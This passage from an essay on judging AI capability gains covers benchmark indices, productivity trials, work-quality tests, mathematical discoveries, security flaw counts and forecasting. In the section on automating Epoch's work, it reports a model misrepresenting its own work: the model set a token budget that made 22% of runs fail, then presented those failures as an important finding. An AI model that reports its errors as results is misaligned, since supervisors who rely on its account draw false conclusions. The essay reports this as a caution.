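The ECI avoids the shortage of long tasks by drawing on many benchmarks, but researchers have doubts about applying IRT to AI. IRT was designed for exams that thousands of people take. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models, and that the models' abilities may cluster instead of spreading out evenly. They simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions, based on six real benchmarks, and compared four ways of estimating the IRT values. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed.

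*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that estimating the difficulty of questions from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than estimating it from a large sample of people. The ECI partly avoids this problem because it uses well over a hundred models to estimate the difficulty of only 41 benchmarks, rather than thousands of questions. But many of those models are closely related and come from the same few laboratories, so they provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated models would.

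Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees of temperature. A rise from 150 to 155 on the ECI may not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 130 to 135. If it isn't, the chart could bend when the pace of improvement hasn't changed, or stay straight when it has. The agreement between three measures only partly answers this objection, because they cover similar subjects. A lag in months is safer, because it depends only on when an earlier model reached the same level, and stretching the scale doesn't change that date.

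Combining benchmarks reduces their independent errors, but not contamination that inflates all of their scores. If 41 benchmarks each had an independent error of the same size, their average would have an error about a sixth as large (1/√41). But if a laboratory's training data inflated its model's score by 3 points on every benchmark, the average would also be 3 points too high. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists contamination among the causes of score differences unrelated to the ability a test is supposed to measure. Separating the effect of contamination from that ability requires results for individual questions, which an index of total scores doesn't contain.

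Errors from contamination can also spread through the links between tests. In the invented example, suppose leaked questions raised the middle model's score on test A from 73% to 88%. Correcting for the leak lowers that model's ability from 2 to 1, test B's difficulty from 3 to 2, and the new model's ability from 4 to 3. The leak therefore made the gap between the old and new models look a third larger than it was, although neither had seen any leaked questions. With dozens of benchmarks and many linking models, one such error has much less effect, but errors caused by a practice common to the whole industry would not average out.

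If contamination inflates every model's score by the same amount, the slope of the trend doesn't change. Contamination creates false acceleration only if it grows over time. It may be growing, because developers now produce reworded training examples in bulk, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure the change.

### Is Anthropic speeding up?

METR used an index of this kind in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free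 use of its models.

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

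Outsiders can't check the AECI directly. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the AECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. Internal tests are less likely to leak onto the web, but Anthropic can end up training toward them, deliberately or not.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's recent and earlier progress. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 at the end of February 2024 to 146.9 at the end of September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a pace of about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier one. But Epoch's data covers releases up to August 13, and no Anthropic model had beaten Fable 5 by then. Measured to that date, the pace was only 1.4 times the earlier one, so moving the end date by two months removes almost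 half of the apparent speed-up.

Some of the gain also came from catching up. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was about 5 points below Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, and Fable 5 was half a point above it. Of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained between those two models, nearly 10 would have come from keeping pace with the line, and the rest from closing the gap. A laboratory that catches up with the frontier will seem to be accelerating even if the frontier advances steadily, as it did on the public index, where Epoch fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026.

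METR didn't rely only on the index, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, while other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the central figure to a general audience. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's two estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times and sharply shortened its forecasts. If the overall figure were 1.4 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.3 times.

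Readers can't judge which figure is closer to the truth, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

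## Trials on real work

Software graded most of the results behind those trend lines. In ordinary work, a client or colleague decides whether a result is good enough, and the time it took also matters. Several research groups have therefore run trials in which people use the models on real tasks or judge the models' output. These trials can show whether a gain appears in practical use, but most are small because each task is expensive.

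### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so people's estimates of time saved can't replace measured times.

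METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task takes when AI is allowed:

| Developers | Change in task time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
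| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, partly because of what participants said and partly because the trial's main flaw would hide a speed-up. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

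Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can change a trial's result completely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial shows no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks they were supposed to do without AI.

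*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweights the data to try to correct for the missing developers and tasks. With values chosen to favour high speed-ups, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% for the trial as a whole. But reweighting can only give more influence to tasks that somebody submitted, so the true figure could be higher if nearly everyone held back the tasks on which AI helps most.

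### Two models on one fixed task

A trial of AI against no AI measures the value of everything AI can do at the time, so even a perfect one would reveal little about a new release. Finding what newer models added would require comparing two such trials. In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. In the second, the developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI. Relative to working without AI, task time therefore fell by 31% between the trials (0.82 / 1.19 = 0.69). If the two estimates are independent, combining their intervals gives a range of 5% to 50% for this fall. The fall also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the trials, including the coding programs, the developers' practice with them, the pay and the choice of tasks.

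METR later tried a design that compares two models directly. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

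A trial that compares a new model with an older one is close to the choice most professional users face, since they already have a model and want to know what they would gain by switching. Nobody in the trial has to give up AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to stay away, and participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. The trial also measures the difference between the models directly, which avoids adding up the errors of two separate trials.

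The pilot suggests that Fable 5's 7.5-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index carries over to people working with the models. But the 1.8-times speedup applies to one task and one level of performance, and progress on a task like this often slows after the easy improvements. Suppose the script originally takes 60 minutes, and people with Opus 4.6 get it down to 32 minutes after 4.4 hours and 30 minutes after eight. People with Fable 5 who get it down to 30 minutes after 4.4 hours would have reached that level 1.8 times as fast, although their script would then be only two minutes faster than the other group's. Also comparing the scripts after eight hours would show whether the better model leads to a better result.

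The task also favours current models because a script's running time is easy to measure. A fixed-task trial on work that depends on judgement, such as the test designs METR's staff rejected, might show a much smaller difference between two models, or none.

### Work compared with a professional's

In other trials, the AI does the work alone and people judge the result. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields from design and video to data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

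When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the index, examined the failed submissions and found that 45.6% fell below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as a truncated video or an empty folder.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain a 20-point lead. The rise from 2.5% is larger, but that earlier score depended on Manus's harness as well as the model inside it. A better harness could prevent some of the early failures, for example by checking that every file exists and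 opens, but it could not so easily make a poor design acceptable.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, also compares AI with professionals. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal briefs, slide presentations and sales forecasts. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how experts judged whether a model's work won, tied or lost against a person's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1's work was judged at least as good as the professionals' in just under half the comparisons. The share for OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10% to about 40% in a little over a year.

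Within about a month, the best AI came close to professionals in one test and failed more than 97% of projects in another. Both tests used human work as the standard, and the main difference between them was the assignments. GDPval gives a model a self-contained task with the documents it needs, while many of the freelance projects require several kinds of file, such as drawings, sound and animation, that have to work together. A claim that a model matches professionals therefore applies only to tasks like those in the test.

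### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Code can pass every automatic test even if no project would accept it. METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and three of its 12 projects, and nearly all the changes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and were not told who or what had written each change.

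The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of these had originally been merged into the projects. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate, so that 34% counts as 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

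METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests. This could be wrong, because the tests in such benchmarks can be overly strict, according to OpenAI. But when METR had maintainers review 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, it found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution for only one task. Correcting for errors at that rate made little difference.

The 24-point gap measures how much a score overstates usefulness at one moment. Scores also overstate the gain from a new model only if the gap is growing. If two models score 50% and 60%, and maintainers' acceptance is 24 points lower for both, the newer one is still 10 points ahead. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their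 release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The trial was also harder than ordinary work because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

### Work that an employer would accept

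Epoch AI judged AI models by the standard it expects of its own employees. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get the best AI agents to do a few of his regular tasks, as he described in an essay for the organisation. The agents failed every task. In October Epoch AI extended the idea to six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Epoch AI, each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

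*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. Every result would still have needed revision or been rejected. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A supervisor who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion from the experiment, even if the model had done everything else well.

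Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard.

Eleven tasks are too few to rule out occasional success. A model that could do a fifth of such tasks to Epoch's standard would still fail all eleven about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, models could take over more and more of its work without ever passing a task on the test.

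### How a large gain and no pass can both be true

Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the best earlier Remote Labor Index score in Anthropic's table, and in the same month it failed to meet Epoch's standard. These results are compatible.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a client accepts it only if it meets all ten. If a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, it gets p¹⁰ of its work accepted:

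| Requirements met | Work accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If work must meet ten independent requirements to be accepted, a model that improves from meeting 65% of requirements to 80% gets only about ten more pieces of work accepted in every hundred. Going from 90% to 99% adds 55. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore understates progress when a model is well below the pass mark and exaggerates it when the model gets close. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had ten such requirements, the rise from 21% to 41.3% would correspond to an increase from 86% to 92% in the share of requirements met. The requirements of real projects are not independent, and evaluators may forgive a small fault, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.

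Maintainers reviewing for METR accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But far more of Opus 4's failures were due to poor code quality alone, whereas the older model's changes had more often failed the tests. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

The hidden progress helps a forecaster judge how close a model is to passing. Its value to an employer depends on how easily someone can find and fix the faults. Hong and colleagues point out that the 65% may come from the easier requirements, so the remaining 35% could take much more than a third of the effort.

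The other part of the explanation is that graders set different standards. An agent succeeds on the Remote Labor Index by doing at least as well as one particular freelancer. Epoch asks whether it could use the work as it would an employee's, which also depends on house style and on decisions that no brief spells out. On GDPx, a benchmark of 206 specialist tasks from the research company SemiAnalysis, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that answers to the legal and financial tasks normally earn nothing unless they pass completely, and that safeguards sometimes block answers in other areas. They also published a ranking with partial credit, because pass-or-fail grading revealed too little about the hardest tasks.

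Results from a strict review are easier to interpret when human work is judged by the same standard. In METR's study, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their projects had previously accepted. Without that comparison, a reader would have blamed the models for rejections that came partly from the reviewers' inconsistency.

To judge a release, it helps to compare the old and new models on the same tasks, graded to the same standard. It also helps to know both how much of the work passes and how far the rest falls short. Percentages from different trials aren't directly comparable.

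### Late results and graders who know the model

Trials with people often finish after newer models have come out. METR collected the data for its first trial between February and June 2025. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account, describes how much more capable models had become since February. The developer could believe that the models of a few months earlier had slowed the work down, but found this much harder to believe of the newer ones. The pilot with Fable 5 appeared on November 30, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2. The newest model in the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about half a year old when METR published the results.

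Epoch could test new models within weeks because it used few tasks and needed no participants. A larger trial would have smaller margins of error, but its results would probably come later, and a model may be replaced only a few months after its release.

Reusing the same task can shorten the wait. Once METR has results for people using one model, it could give the task to a new group using the next model and compare the two groups' results. This works only if the new participants are about as skilled as the earlier ones and the task isn't in the new model's training data. Random assignment meets the first condition only when both groups take part in the same trial.

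Participants' expectations can also distort the results. Those who know they have the newest model may give it harder parts of the task and work more enthusiastically, while those with the old one may try less hard. Testers can hide the model's name, but experienced users may recognise its style. Hiding who or what produced a finished piece of work from graders is easier, and GDPval and the merge study both did so. In a trial of AI against no AI, participants always know whether they are using AI, and those in METR's first group were wrong even about whether it had saved them time.

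## What users and researchers observe after release

Trials with people are small and slow, but once a model is released, people use it for far more work than any tester could plan. Researchers can then track discoveries made with it, whether later models keep its abilities, and whether customers keep getting the same model. None of this happens under controlled conditions, so any apparent gain in ability may have other causes.

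### The Erdős problems of October 2025

Open problems protect against memorized answers only if they are still unsolved, and a list can show a problem as open years after somebody solved it.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogs the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, described this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil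 deleted his post.

Finding those papers was useful, and mathematicians soon did much more of it. According to a list started by the mathematician Terence Tao, AI tools later helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches. This is evidence that models are good at searching, but not that they can prove new theorems.

### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. The conjecture concerns two quantities that can be computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

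determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and permanent of an n × n table are both sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. The subtractions allow shortcuts that make the determinant much easier to compute, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. This conjecture is written as VP ≠ VNP.

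Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps is at least

exp( c × (log n)^(4/3) ) = n^( c × (log n)^(1/3) )

where c is some positive constant. The exponent on the right grows without limit as n grows, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3 and is slightly weaker. Both are far below 2ⁿ.

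The mistake of October 2025 is very unlikely here, because complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, had pursued this conjecture for decades and would have known of an existing proof. Faulty grading is also implausible, since both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls the result complexity theory's most important of the year so far, but says it doesn't provide a technique for the more famous question of P versus NP, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

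Another result from the same day is better evidence of what customers can get, because outsiders produced it with a model on general sale. Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked and simplified the work.

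It also helps to compare what the same expert said at different times. In September 2025, after GPT-5 had helped him with a proof, Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper correctly and well (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he described complete proofs of a central conjecture in his own field.

### Attempts as well as successes

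A list of discoveries is more informative when the laboratory also gives the number of attempts. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on hundreds of mathematical problems from a model it had not yet put on sale. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) puts the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. If each result settled one problem, the success rate would be 5% for 200 results and 20% for 800. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for human guidance.

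OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If this average leaves out failed attempts, it understates the computing needed for each discovery. In that case, if 10% of attempts succeeded and every attempt used the same amount of computing, each result would take the equivalent of about 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

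Epoch AI has published an unusually full record of failures. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered important and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more. These are the results over all attempts:

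| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A news story could truthfully report that Astra solved an open Erdős problem for $47. But Epoch spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved.

The repeated attempts also make it easier to compare models. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, every time for less than $300, while the four other models, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, solved neither. A model as capable as Astra would very probably have solved at least one of them. The score of two problems to none would be weak evidence by itself, since a model with a 3% chance on each of the 68 problems would solve none of them about 13% of the time.

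The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low as a measure of mathematical ability. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it also had to formalize an earlier theorem that the Lean library lacked.

A reported failure can make a later success more informative. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. The model did raise the proven minimum share of zeros on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic published this in August and didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. By late November, Aaronson was referring to Anthropic's proof of a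 generalized version of the hypothesis. Because Anthropic reported the earlier failure, readers can date the advance to within a few months, although Anthropic may also have used much more computing power in the later attempt.

### Security flaws

Software flaws are easier to count than theorems because organizations list them in a public catalog as CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws by itself. It gave the model to selected companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

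Epoch AI (2026) counted the CVEs of high or critical severity published by 21 major organizations. There were about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. July's total was five times the pre-Mythos monthly record of about 490. Such counts change as organizations revise their severity ratings. Epoch first put the old record at about 440, which made June's total 3.5 times the record instead of a little over three times.

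The number of published flaws depends on more than the model:

flaws published = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort × share published

If the share of discovered flaws that get published stayed constant, a fivefold rise in published flaws could come from twice the effort and 2.5 times as many flaws found per unit of effort, or from four times the effort and only 1.25 times the yield. Effort certainly rose, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and OpenAI started a similar program. Flaws are also published some time after they are found, and Anthropic says Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 serious ones, so the monthly counts could keep rising for some time even if the searching stopped.

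Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to separate ability from effort. It cites a report by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole program, so AISLE's result doesn't prove that the small models would have found these flaws.

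Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had reportedly already searched with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools, but those tools may have left little to find. A fair comparison would give each model the same budget on the same unsearched code.

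The evidence is stronger for exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had called the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

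Epoch concluded that Mythos was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was less clear. That advantage may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. This would still save companies a lot of work, but it would be a smaller improvement than a fivefold rise in disclosures might suggest.

### Rivals and cheaper models

Other developers can usually reproduce a real ability before long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Losing the lead quickly doesn't count against a model's original gain. When a rival developer with different training and software reaches the same level, the gain is less likely to depend on one laboratory's set-up, although both developers may have trained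 their models towards the same benchmarks.

Rivals may also match only part of a new model's ability. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level. But the British and American test of Kimi K3 that summer still found a large gap in the ability to exploit bugs.

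Falling cost is another sign that an ability has lasted. The useful figure is the cost of a success rather than the price of a token:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose a new flagship model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $50. Six months later, a smaller model costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs $10. The smaller model is less reliable, but it keeps most of the ability at a fifth of the cost per success. This comparison assumes that users can easily recognize failures. If checking each attempt costs another $30, the costs per success rise to $125 and $110, and most of the saving disappears.

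A cheap model needs fresh tasks for this test, because its developer may have trained it on public questions or on the larger model's answers to them. Similarly, once somebody publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may have trained on it. Epoch plans to compare future models only on Erdős problems that nobody had solved before the models' training ended. Failures on the other problems will still be informative, since a model that can't solve a problem with a published solution is unlikely to be stronger than one that solved it without help.

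According to Axios, Anthropic estimated that Mythos produced a set of Windows exploits for about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. If a later model costs as much to produce exploits of similar difficulty, it has matched Mythos's ability on this task but hasn't lowered the cost.

### Changes in the model that customers get

A model can change after release while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

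- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests from August 5. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
- A faulty setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- A compiler error sometimes made the system drop the most probable token altogether.

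Users complained about the quality of Claude's responses in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

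A benchmark could easily miss the first bug. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of 500 tasks, with one request per task, and the routing error ruins every answer it affects. If the error affects 0.8% of requests, the score falls by 0.64 points, much less than the standard error of 1.8 points. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, the score would fall by 12.8 points, but only a test run during that hour would have detected the drop.

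Individual users could be badly affected even though average quality across all requests hardly changed. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so a long task could get worse responses from start to finish.

What users observe also depends on which company's service they use to reach the model. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so users of the two services could reasonably disagree about whether Sonnet 4 had become worse. A tester who repeats a benchmark months later should use the same service as before, though a drop in the score may still be due to a fault in how the company runs the model.

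### Forecasts written down beforehand

After an advance, people tend to misremember what they expected. Forecasts with a date and a number prevent this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months would have been about right for the next six to 18 months.

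Todd's forecasts were also too slow. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype.

Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI compared the median predictions in a survey with the scores that AI systems had reached by the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
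| FrontierMath | 40 | 40.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60 | 72.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62 | 82 |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. For OSWorld, Epoch later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. Todd's scoring covers a longer and later period, so both findings can be correct.

If forecasters usually underestimate progress, a model that beats their forecast may only be continuing the existing trend. Comparing the model with the trend line as well as the forecast helps to show whether the release is unusual.

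Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, about AI in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could have made more than half of the readers right. If someone's 90% ranges are well judged and independent, about nine in ten should contain the result, and the chance that only five or fewer out of ten do is less than 1 in 500. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because one unexpected advance can make many of them wrong at once.

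Forecasters should also specify how their forecasts will be graded. State of AI Report will grade the nine forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) a year after publication. One is that an agent that has worked for a customer for a month will fail only half as often on new tasks as it did at the start, even though the underlying model stays the same. This is worth predicting because Epoch found little evidence in July that models improve with experience when they repeatedly play a complex board game. But graders could disagree about the result unless they settle in advance which agents count and how to choose the new tasks.

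### A tracking schedule

Anyone who depends on a model can combine these checks. The schedule below is for a specific claim, such as that a new model solves 12 percentage points more of a company's programming tasks than the old one.

| When | What to record or retest | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | Exact model name, service, settings, harness, budget and price; old and new models' results on each private task; forecasts with 90% ranges for the later dates | The gain on private tasks is no larger than chance could produce |
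| Three months | The new model on the original tasks; both models on newly written tasks; outside tests; attempts behind announced discoveries | The gain is clearly smaller on the new tasks, or outsiders can't reproduce it in a comparable set-up |
| Six months | The successor, a cheaper model and a rival on another new set; cost per success | The successor falls back to the old model's level on tasks of the same kind |
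| Twelve months | All the forecasts; the share of real work that people accepted; the time they spent checking and fixing it | Results fall below the forecast ranges, or accepted work has not increased despite regular use |

If the model's score on the original tasks has fallen after three months, the company may be serving the model differently. If that score holds steady but the model's lead over the old model shrinks on new tasks, the release-day gain was probably specific to the original tasks. Refusals by a safeguard limit what customers can do with the model but don't show that it lacks the underlying ability, so testers should record them separately.

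The old model may no longer be available six or twelve months after the new model's release. A tester can prepare by downloading an open-weight model on release day and running it on every new set of tasks to gauge how hard they are. Nobody can withdraw or alter that copy, but the tester must also keep its harness and settings fixed.

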